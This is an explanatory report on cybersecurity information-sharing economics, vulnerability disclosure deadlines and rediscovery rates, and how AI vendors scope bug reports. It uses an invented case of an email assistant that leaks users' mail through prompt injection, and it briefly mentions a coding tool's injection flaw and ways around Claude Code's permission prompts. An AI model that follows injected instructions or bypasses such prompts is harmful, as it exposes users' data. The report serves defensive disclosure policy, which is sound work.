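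In the simplest version, knowledge from a partner is a perfect substitute for a company's own spending. Suppose each company would spend 10 alone, and a binding agreement makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.67 and receives knowledge worth 3.33 from the other, so both are exactly as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

If one company stops sharing, its partner receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. The first company still gets half of that, worth 5, so it needs to spend only 5 itself. It gains by withholding because its partner has to spend more and it shares in the results. The partner has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, each spends 10 again. Gordon and colleagues prove that, in their general model, companies that choose freely share nothing in equilibrium.

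Even enforced sharing doesn't always make companies safer. In one example, a company that receives shared knowledge cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company is still better off because the savings outweigh the extra risk.

The model leaves out embarrassment and assumes that neither company profits when the other is breached. Companies in the model free-ride even though sharing is safe for them, so anonymity alone cannot prevent free-riding. But the model covers only a single round between two companies. Real members deal with each other repeatedly and can cut off a partner that shares nothing, provided someone can see who contributes. Companies also often find attack indicators during investigations they had to do anyway, so sharing them may require less goodwill than sharing expensive research.

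One proposed remedy is to charge each member for the breaches that other members suffer, and to pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. In equilibrium the charges and subsidies cancel out on average, and each company has reason to care about everyone's security. But the sharing body would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk, which seems unrealistic. A simpler approach is for an intermediary to track contributions privately and give more access to members that provide useful information. Counting reports alone would reward junk and punish members that want to help but can't. The 2022 audit found that smaller agencies and companies often lacked the staff to produce machine-readable indicators, although they could write reports and email them.

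Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding customers and prices. In their model, two companies with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set prices. Sharing has a "leakage cost" because information about a breach may get out and drive customers away. But sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival's product. The rival can then raise its price, which leaves the first company room to raise its own. Companies therefore share some information voluntarily, and share more when they are larger or their products are closer substitutes.

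Anonymity could lower the costs of leakage. In the formula that Gal-Or and Ghose use to illustrate these costs, halving them doubles the amount each company shares, provided that security spending stays fixed and the company has more information to share. The amount also rises in proportion to the benefit that the rival receives. If withholding the name halved both the leakage costs and the information's usefulness to the rival, the amount shared would stay the same.

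The hopeful result depends on favourable assumptions. When shared knowledge lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, the rival can cut its prices, and the incentive to share weakens. If sharing made customers less confident in the rival, neither company would share anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that companies tell the truth, though they acknowledge that companies may not. Even with these assumptions, the companies share less than would be best for society.

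Leading AI developers are large and sell close substitutes, so they seem to fit the optimistic model. But a jailbreak report can spare a rival expensive testing, which is closer to the case in which sharing backfires. Neither pair of predictions has been tested against much data, and both groups of economists asked for empirical studies of real sharing organisations.

### People who never hear about the attack

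An anonymous warning may protect other companies without informing the insurer's clients, whose mail leaked and who might want to change passwords or watch for fraud. The companies that receive the warning can't tell these clients, because they don't know which firm was attacked. If the insurer believes it has met its duty by sending the warning, the clients won't be told.

An intermediary can ask each submitter whether it has told the people affected, and make clear that an anonymous report does not replace telling them or giving any notice the law requires. Tarn hosts the assistant, so it may also be able to search its records for the same attack and alert every customer that was hit, without revealing which one reported it. The alert would go to the insurer and other businesses, which would still have to tell their own clients.

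### Evidence from conventional security

The number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to a 2024 inspector general's audit covered in FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Most of the drop came from the federal collection, which fell from about 9.5 million indicators in 2021 to 414,000 in 2022. The audit traced much of the decline to a federal agency that stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns (The Washington Times, 2024). CISA also paused its efforts to promote the service in May 2022 without explaining why.

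The 93% figure is less reliable than it looks. For their 2022 report, the auditors tried to verify the 2020 total of about 12 million indicators but couldn't, partly because CISA gave them contradictory documents. The number of participants, which is less uncertain, also fell, from 304 in 2020 to 150 in 2021, 135 in 2022 and 88 in 2023.

Most of the participants who left had gone before March 2022, when CISA finished an upgrade that, among other things, let submitters remain anonymous. Participation kept falling until 2023, so the new option wasn't enough to reverse the decline. It may still have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the pause in promotion two months later. Indicators recovered to more than 10 million in 2024, but largely because of the one security platform. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their views and heard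 from 10, all private. Those they interviewed found AIS useful, though people who had given up on it were presumably less likely to reply.

Studies of threat feeds give a better idea of how often sources confirm one another. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second did so about a month after the first, on average.

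Because feeds overlap so little, a company that waits for three independent reports would ignore nearly everything, and by the time a second report arrives the attacker may have moved on. The low overlap also makes a missing second report weak evidence against an indicator. Combining feeds should improve coverage, but the 14 security professionals interviewed for *A different cup of TI?*, who paid for such feeds, cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. A sharing scheme that sends them ten times as many unexplained indicators may not help them.

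Knowing the supplier does not guarantee quality either. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea leaves*, measured a broad range of public and commercial feeds, using outside data to examine their coverage and accuracy, and found significant limitations in both kinds. Recipients generally know who publishes these feeds, so some problems that people might blame on anonymity would remain even if every source were named.

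Sharing can still turn up threats that existing systems miss. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, in *Helping hands*, studied a large community that exchanged threat information during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community was most useful on a new subject that established sources barely covered, which is encouraging for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. However, some of the domains that other systems had not flagged may have been mistakes.

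There is less to measure for AI attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues examined the AI Vulnerability Database, a catalogue that accepts contributions from anyone, and found 40 vulnerabilities and only ten reports on its public site, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. They also warn that many attacks on AI systems go unreported. The Frontier Model Forum's accounts of its private channel contain no figures to compare with those for AIS or the commercial feeds. The Forum's members could repeat the overlap study on their own collections of jailbreaks and publish only the percentages, without revealing who had found what.

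## How long should a flaw stay secret before it is published?

In the invented case of the leaking email assistant, Mara Lind gave Tarn 90 days before she would publish. A longer window would give Tarn more time to write and test a fix. It would also give attackers more time to find the same flaw, while the assistant's users don't know they should switch it off. If Lind publishes before the fix is ready, users can protect themselves, but attackers learn of the flaw too. The best length depends largely on how the vendor responds to a deadline and how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime.

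### How a deadline affects the vendor

Vendors bear only part of the harm from a slow fix. If attackers read people's mail through Tarn's assistant, Tarn may lose some customers, but the people whose mail leaked suffer most of the harm. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this problem economically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a planner acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw private, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching early costs the vendor more because it has to take engineers off other work, while patching late harms users more. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, so the planner does best to shorten the window so that the vendor patches sooner.

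In a simplified version with invented numbers, a patch costs Tarn $2,025,000 divided by the number of days it takes, so halving the time doubles the cost. Attacks cause average losses of $1,000 a day while the flaw is private, because somebody might find it, and $10,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. Tarn bears a quarter of these losses and chooses the patch date that costs it least.

| Lind publishes | Tarn patches | Cost of the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
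|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the patch | Day 90 | $22,500 | $90,000 | $112,500 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Day 20 | Day 28 | $71,000 | $105,000 | $176,000 |
| At once | Day 28 | $71,000 | $285,000 | $356,000 |

With a 45-day window, Tarn patches exactly on time, because each day of delay would save it only about $1,000 in engineering and cost it $2,500, its quarter of the losses. A 20-day window backfires because Tarn finds it cheaper to miss the deadline than to rush. The flaw is then public and unpatched for more than a week, and anyone can use it to attack Tarn's users.

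Suppose AI makes the flaw easier to find, so that losses while it is private rise to $4,000 a day. The best window falls from 45 days to about 28. A shorter window would do harm, because Tarn won't patch before day 28 even if the flaw is public. If AI also halved the cost of patching, the best window would fall to about 20 days. So the case for much shorter deadlines depends on AI speeding up repairs as well as discovery.

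Arora and colleagues extend the model to let the vendor choose patch quality, and find that a longer window does not always produce a better patch. They also let some users protect themselves without a patch, as Tarn's customers could by switching the assistant off. That gives the planner more leverage and makes a shorter window worthwhile, although users who can't protect themselves may end up worse off.

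*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also models the attacker's choices. It counts releasing an update as disclosure, because attackers can study the update to find the flaw and some users won't bother to install it. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update reveals a flaw they probably wouldn't have found. AI makes searching easier, so it strengthens the case for disclosure in this model too.

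There is some evidence that publishing a flaw speeds up patching. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability reports, to estimate that disclosure multiplies a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For a vendor with a 1% chance of patching on any given day, that would cut the typical wait from about ten weeks to four. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and vendors in general responded faster to severe flaws. The data are from the early 2000s, and they show the effect of publishing a flaw, which may differ from the effect of threatening to publish it on a set date.

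More recent figures come from *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research. It sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days, and found that the median wait for a release was 96 to 119 days each year since 2016 for the flaws vendors fixed. Vendors may be working to the deadline, as the economic model predicts, or they may need more than three months. Google's Chrome team is much faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for reports from outsiders. That suggests many vendors could speed up, but Google is rich and Chrome updates itself, so a small company with software inside hospital equipment might not be able to do the same.

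### The arithmetic of rediscovery

Suppose a second party has a constant chance *r* of finding the flaw each day. The chance that nobody finds it on a given day is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it for *T* days is (1 − *r*)ᵀ, which is very close to e^(−*rT*) when *r* is small. The probability of rediscovery within *T* days is therefore about 1 − e^(−*rT*). The two rates below are illustrative.

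| Window | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.7% | 7% |
| 30 days | 3% | 26% |
| 45 days | 4% | 36% |
| 60 days | 6% | 45% |
| 90 days | 9% | 59% |

At the lower rate, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance of rediscovery by about 6 percentage points, which hardly justifies a dispute with the vendor. At the higher rate, it reduces the chance by 33 points.

Publishing a flaw sooner lowers the chance that someone else finds it before publication, but it can still leave users less safe. Suppose *r* is 0.01 and Tarn needs 60 days to fix the flaw whatever Lind does. If Lind waits for the fix, a second finder will know about the flaw for an average of about 15 days before the fix arrives, counting the cases with no second finder as zero. If she publishes on day 30, that average falls to about 4 days before publication, but then everybody knows about the flaw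 for the remaining 30 days. Users are then exposed for an average of about 34 days, more than twice as long, and to far more potential attackers.

If the deadline instead gets Tarn to finish by day 30, the average exposure is only 4 days. Almost all the benefit of a short window comes from the vendor working faster, so a high rediscovery rate justifies an early deadline only if the vendor can meet it or users can defend themselves without a fix.

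### Measured rates before AI

The two best-known measurements date from 2017 and differ widely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the think tank RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used data on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group they call BUSBY. They measured what share of the underlying flaws other people had found and disclosed. The median share was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, while 40% had become known over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. The 90-day figure corresponds to a daily rate of about 0.0001, a tenth of the lower rate in the table.

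*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead looked for duplicate reports to software makers. Of 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, 12.7% were reported by more than one party. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. In the first month alone, it was 6.9% and 13.9%, or very roughly 0.2% and 0.5% a day.

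The BUSBY figures may be lower because the group was looking for unusual flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who develop private exploits look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who look for flaws to publish. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and possibly unrepresentative. The dataset also records only discoveries that became public, so it would miss a rival intelligence agency's discovery of the same flaw if the agency kept it secret.

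Herr and colleagues instead count finders who report flaws, which could include Google's own automated testing system. Their figures may also be too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out, and some projects don't record duplicates. For example, two parties independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

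The constant daily rate is also a poor approximation of the Chrome data. If 6.9% of flaws had a second finder in the first month and the rate never changed, about 58% would have one within a year, but the measured figure was 10.2%. Several people find the easy flaws quickly, while the rest can stay hidden for a long time. The count also slows as patches come out.

The timing of rediscoveries weakens the case for cutting the disclosure window from 90 days to 30. More than 60% of rediscoveries in both Chrome and Android came in the first month, before a 30-day window would have closed. On these figures, the shorter window would have avoided rediscovery for at most 3 in 100 Chrome flaws and 8 in 100 Android flaws. To beat most second finders, the vendors would have needed to fix the easily found flaws within days.

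It is also unclear how often a second finder is an attacker. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites evidence that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from those that paid researchers report. It argues that this difference matters less over long periods, because the measured overlap grows with time. Over 90 days, though, counting duplicate reports from honest researchers could considerably overstate the danger that an attacker will find the same flaw.

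### Reports of rediscovery in 2026

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. An employee who sorted such reports said that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow within days. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw without reporting it.

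If the ten earlier reports had come at a steady rate, the chance of a second finder would have been about 81% within a week and more than 99% within 30 days. A 30-day window would have been almost as useless as a 90-day one for this flaw. But one case is weak evidence about the average flaw. Herr and colleagues found a flaw with 11 duplicates long before today's AI tools, and many people probably test for free-shopping flaws.

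The organisations that have shortened their deadlines also report that rediscovery is becoming more common. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes the rate rising as models improve. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws in widely used software. Both organisations report many flaws, so they are well placed to notice a change. Neither gave a rate with its announcement, so it's hard to tell whether the daily chance of rediscovery is now closer to 0.001 or 0.01.

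*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes an exchange in which some open-source maintainers drew a stronger conclusion. Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, because a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question.

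Attackers could plausibly find a flaw on their own if a cheap public model finds it in one pass. This is much less plausible if finding it took weeks of searching with an unreleased model and expert guidance. A finder could test how easy the flaw is to find by giving several public models the same code and a general request to look for flaws. If most of them find it quickly, a long embargo protects very little. If none does, the finder has some reason to allow more time, though attackers may still find it.

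### The new deadlines

The convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, which Project Zero popularised, assumes that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, that anyone else will take a while to find it, that the vendor therefore has a comfortable head start, and that attackers will need days or weeks after the patch comes out to work out how to exploit what it fixed. Anand says these assumptions no longer hold. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure periods for similar reasons.

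These policies cover flaws that the organisations find in other people's products, mostly ordinary software. They do not bind Lind or anyone else who reports a flaw in an AI model. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. A separate policy governs most reports from outside researchers about Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's 30 days therefore applies to publishing flaws in other people's products and does not commit the company to repairing Claude in that time.

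| In force from | Project Zero | Anthropic, high or critical | Anthropic, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2026 | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| 1 January 2027 | 90 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 February 2027 | 60 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 January 2028 | 30 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Project Zero calls its policy "Full X" because it will publish each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting come under a separate Google policy. Project Zero may publish early if somebody else has already made the details public, and it will publish early if the vendor asks. In rare cases, such as the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, it has allowed more time, and it expects to do so again.

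Before November, Project Zero gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix. Dropping the extra 30 days makes early fixes more valuable. Under a 30-day policy, users have 25 days to update before the details come out if the vendor patches on day 5, but only one day if it patches on day 29.

Silvanovich argues for the change by saying that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anand's experience supports this. With a language model's help, he turned a published set of fixes for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. But *SoK* reports that the time from disclosure to attacks has not noticeably shortened. Attackers evidently don't use every opportunity as soon as it appears, so withholding the details for a few weeks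 may still protect some users.

Anthropic still allows for this delay, and will usually wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, down from 45. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The window for flaws already under attack remains seven days, which may be extended by another seven. If a maintainer does not reply to the first report within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It will agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.

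The new deadlines do not apply to flaws that Anthropic's AI tools find and no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to those flaws. This gap could become large if AI tools find more flaws than people have time to review.

OpenAI had taken the opposite approach in June 2025, when its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines "open-ended by default", though the company kept the right to publish when it sees a public interest. OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones that might take longer to fix well. Anthropic also expected models to get better at finding flaws, but gave more weight to the chance that other people's models would find the same ones. OpenAI's approach suits a cooperative vendor with a flaw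 that is hard to fix, but it gives up the pressure on slow vendors that makes a deadline useful in the model of Arora and colleagues.

### Should severe flaws have shorter deadlines?

Anthropic gives vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, while Project Zero sets one deadline for everything it reports. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw could do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. She says a vendor may reasonably decide to fix a minor flaw later, but it is no less available to attackers.

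Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with independent researchers, gave Herr and colleagues rediscovery rates for five tiers of severity. Researchers had rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in the top tier, 28.1% in the second and 25.8% in the third. The most severe flaws were the least likely to be rediscovered, perhaps because they are harder to find.

That could be a reason to give severe flaws more time, but the potential damage also matters. On Bugcrowd's figures, a top-tier flaw has greater expected harm than a second-tier one if it would do at least 1.7 times as much damage, and the real difference is often far larger. If the vendor's engineers can work on only one, they should usually start with the more severe flaw. This favours setting different deadlines by severity, as long as people can agree on which flaws are severe.

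Vendors and researchers often can't agree on how severe a flaw is. Open Source Security's *vulnerability economics* (2026) observes that companies can more easily delay or skip fixing a less severe flaw, while researchers who want prestige hope to find critical ones. Under Anthropic's policy, moving a flaw from "high" to "medium" gives the vendor 15 more days, and Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about the rating. If there is credible evidence of attacks, Anthropic applies the seven-day window whatever the maintainer's rating.

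Project Zero has less to gain from distinguishing flaws by severity because it reports only substantially severe ones. It also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and wants a policy that both it and vendors can automate. With a single deadline, vendors can't dispute which one applies. For a finder whose reports range from trivial to catastrophic, Anthropic's split seems more sensible. Jailbreaks would be harder to sort by severity, because the damage depends on what people do with the model's answers.

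### Objections from vendors and maintainers

The most serious objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw can cause the attacks that disclosure is supposed to prevent. Red Hat's *security embargoes* defends private handling because vendors need time to develop, test and package a fix, and without an embargo users would be defenceless in the meantime. Red Hat distributes Linux, whose components come from many separate projects, so several groups may have to finish their work before its customers are safe. Fox (2026), also writing for Red Hat, argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, despite AI's speed.

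Vendors raised the same danger when Project Zero consulted them. Silvanovich accepts that waiting still has some short-term benefit, so Project Zero is phasing in the 30-day window over more than a year. Whether that phase-in is long enough depends on how quickly vendors improve. Fixed flaws in the Zero Day Initiative's most recent quarter took a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, though the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 flaws. At that speed, a 30-day window would leave most flaws public for months before their fixes arrived.

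In the *SoK* data, Chrome fixed flaws in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder, faster than it fixed flaws from other outside reports. These reports may include better explanations or suggested patches, or they may describe simpler flaws. The data can't show which, but they show that a 30-day window is realistic for at least one large product.

Vendors also told Project Zero that a short deadline could distort their priorities. Suppose a company has one team to fix two flaws. Project Zero reported one with a 30-day deadline, and a customer reported the other, which is more dangerous, without a deadline. The company may fix the less dangerous flaw first to avoid bad publicity. Project Zero answers that gradual pressure should lead vendors to improve their whole repair process until they can fix everything quickly. That is a reasonable long-term hope, but it doesn't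 help the users of a company that has to choose this month.

Some vendors warned that a deadline nobody can meet may have no effect. If a company knows it will miss day 30, it may stop trying and work to its own schedule. This happens in the example with Tarn, where the patch arrives on day 28 under both a 20-day window and immediate publication. A finder could limit the damage by asking for a temporary protection within 30 days, such as switching off the affected feature, and allowing more time for the permanent repair. Silvanovich encourages vendors to plan for such measures, since an attacker may find the flaw before any defender does.

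Volunteers who maintain open-source software have less room to speed up. Seifried (2012), of Red Hat's security team, warned in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that extra demands on them could harm users much more than a few early leaks. Unlike a company, which can hire another engineer, a volunteer with a full-time job may just stop maintaining the project. People who use AI tools to find flaws can now send one volunteer more reports in a week than used to arrive in a year.

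Anthropic responds by including guidance with each report and, where possible, a patch or a temporary protection. It also agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch, and offers some of them free scanning and six months of free access to Claude. Lucas Holt, another participant in the maintainers' discussion, thought that finders who go public should at least use their AI to supply a possible patch, and Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed. This help is useful, but somebody still has to check that a suggested patch fixes the flaw and doesn't break anything else. For a project with one maintainer, a limit on the number of open reports may matter more than free tools.

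Stanley wrote as a maintainer and coordinator for large projects, and he saw the volume of reports as a reason to give up on embargoes. Private handling is slow because only a few trusted people may work on the flaw, whereas anyone can help write and test the fix once the flaw is public. A large project with many active contributors might therefore finish a fix sooner in the open, but a small project would probably be exposed to attackers without getting the extra help.

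## How do AI vendors handle reports, and what do they negotiate?

Before Mara Lind can discuss disclosure dates with Tarn, she has to find out where to send her report and whether Tarn considers a misbehaving assistant a security problem. Many AI companies don't make this clear.

### Who accepts reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the names from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine AI categories. For each company, they looked for a reporting channel in the contact files that some websites publish for security researchers, on the main bug bounty platforms (which host programmes that pay for reports) and through web searches, then checked the company's own site.

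Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 companies, or 36%. They may have missed a few channels, but a finder would probably have missed them too. About 40% of companies ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Channels were missing most often among data science and machine-learning platforms, where 68% had none, compared with 8% of companies that provide models.

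Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues split the AI-related text in those policies into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher then labelled the rest.

*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), a conference poster, presents the same figures without new data, so they still date from August 2025. The 18% may well be too low by now, since seven companies addressed AI flaws for the first time in the first eight months of 2025.

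### Which flaws are in scope

Piao and colleagues also counted how many policies explicitly include or exclude each type of flaw. These are some of the types:

| Type of flaw | Include it | Exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
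| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are so small that if one more vendor had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the acceptance rate for jailbreaks would have risen from 27% to 36%. Still, vendors clearly prefer reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule. Lind would do better to call her report "an outsider can read a user's mail" than "prompt injection", even though both describe the same flaw.

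Eight vendors justified exclusions by saying the flaw had no demonstrated security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned trouble reproducing the behaviour. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, and that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid.

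These are decent reasons not to pay for reports, but weaker reasons not to accept them. If a jailbreak helps someone plan an attack, the victims are people other than the user. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so the figures probably overstate the share of visible failures and miss break-ins that get no publicity.

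### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups, calling 46 of them "proactive" because they explain what to do with an AI report. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain the rules in some detail. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI was among these eight, but it has since opened a paid programme for some AI flaws.

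The largest group is the 115 "silent" companies, whose policies do not mention AI, although they may still act on a report. Cursor, for example, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine, even though its policy did not mention such flaws. Of the silent vendors, 49 use outside platforms whose submission forms now offer AI categories, so a finder can file a report but cannot be sure the vendor will consider it in scope.

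The last group, "restrictive", contains 103 companies. The label is harsh for most of them, because 96 have no channel and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. A start-up that has never thought about disclosure might respond well to a polite email. A company that has written an exclusion has already decided against accepting these reports, though the Brazilian bank Nubank described its exclusion as temporary.

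Piao and colleagues recommend that a vendor whose product is built on another company's model either forward reports to the model's developer or name the models it uses and point finders to the right policy. Otherwise finders have to work out from the outside where the flaw lies. For example, Microsoft tells finders in its *Copilot Bounty Program* to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, but someone who sees only Copilot's answer may be unable to tell whether the model or Microsoft's code around it went wrong.

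### The rules at four large vendors

The table below covers the main rules that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set for people who report flaws in their products. Safe harbour means a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the stated rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Aims for 3 business days | 3 business days | "Promptly" | No guaranteed time |
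| Jailbreaks | Outside the public bounties; separate form | Outside the bounty; separate email address | Outside the AI bounty; reports welcome | Usually no bounty; reports welcome |
| Prompt injection | In scope if it hijacks another user's agent at least 50% of the time | Not named in the bounty rules | Outside the AI bounty; reports welcome | Usually no bounty unless it affects someone besides the attacker |
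| Publication | Needs OpenAI's authorisation | Needs Anthropic's written confirmation | Needs "reasonable advance notice" | After the fix; exploit details 30 days later |
| Safe harbour | Yes | Yes, if Anthropic judges that the finder acted in good faith | None in the main bounty rules | Yes, for research within the bounty terms |
| Main bounty conditions | Confidentiality; no threats | First reproducible report, with a working demonstration | First report; early publication usually forfeits the reward | Confidentiality; the finder sets no deadline |

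OpenAI (2025) gives the response time in its policy on assigning CVEs, and OpenAI (2026) sets the 50% threshold in its announcement of a "Safety Bug Bounty" for AI-specific risks. The rest of OpenAI's column comes mainly from a July 2024 copy of its security bounty's rules. SecurityWeek reports that the newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions.

Anthropic's column comes from its bounty rules of May 2026. That month, Anthropic (2026) closed a separate programme for unpaid reports and sent everyone to the bounty programme. Google's column comes from its general bounty rules as of February 2025 and the AI bounty it launched in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the new bounty's exclusions. Microsoft last updated the terms in its *Bounty Program Guidelines* on 20 November 2026.

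None of the four promises to repair a flaw by a fixed date. A quick acknowledgement is useful because Lind then knows that a person has the report, but it commits the vendor to almost nothing else. OpenAI's 2024 rules come closest to a timetable, with its security team aiming to authorise publication within 90 days. That was only an aim, and OpenAI could give or withhold permission whether or not it had fixed the flaw.

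Some vendors ask researchers to wait longer before publishing flaws than they wait themselves. Anthropic, for example, will generally publish flaws in other companies' products after a fixed number of days, but it asks people who find flaws in its own systems to wait for written confirmation, with no maximum wait. It also says it fully supports researchers' right to publish. Setting a maximum wait, even a long one, would make that support more concrete.

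OpenAI keeps similar freedom for itself. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it may publish a flaw in another company's product if the vendor does not respond, or if the two sides differ materially over severity or patching. A researcher who is bound by OpenAI's bounty rules and has the same disagreement with OpenAI needs its permission to publish. This difference is partly defensible, because a large company's security team can be expected to judge risks more reliably than an unknown member of the public, but that team also has an interest in keeping its employer's flaws quiet.

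### Is it a vulnerability, and how serious is it?

The vendor and the finder first have to settle whether the behaviour counts as a vulnerability. If the vendor says it doesn't, there may be no bounty, no CVE and no urgency about a fix. Finders usually have a stronger case if they can show harm to another user. Under Microsoft's rules, a prompt injection that affects only the attacker typically earns nothing, while one that exposes someone else's mail may qualify.

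How often the attack works also matters. OpenAI's 50% threshold makes a report easy to check. If an attack succeeds half the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing ten failures. But the threshold also excludes unreliable attacks that are still dangerous. Lind's attack works on only 3% of attempts, yet an attacker who sent it to 100 people would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. Lind could ask for an exception because email is cheap to send, but she would have no right to one.

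A vendor may also accept that a flaw is real but say that it already knows about it. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a broad repair for ways around Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask the user before the coding tool runs a command. It still welcomed reports but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. Microsoft may not pay for flaws in categories where it is investigating broad mitigations. It makes sense to repair a whole category at once and not pay for every version of the same mistake, but the finder can't see the vendor's internal list and has to trust that her flaw was on it.

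Next, the vendor and the finder discuss severity, which affects the size of the bounty and how soon engineers look at the flaw. In Microsoft's Copilot programme, a complete report of an information disclosure flaw earns $12,000 if Microsoft rates the flaw critical, $6,000 if important, $2,000 if moderate and nothing if low. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much.

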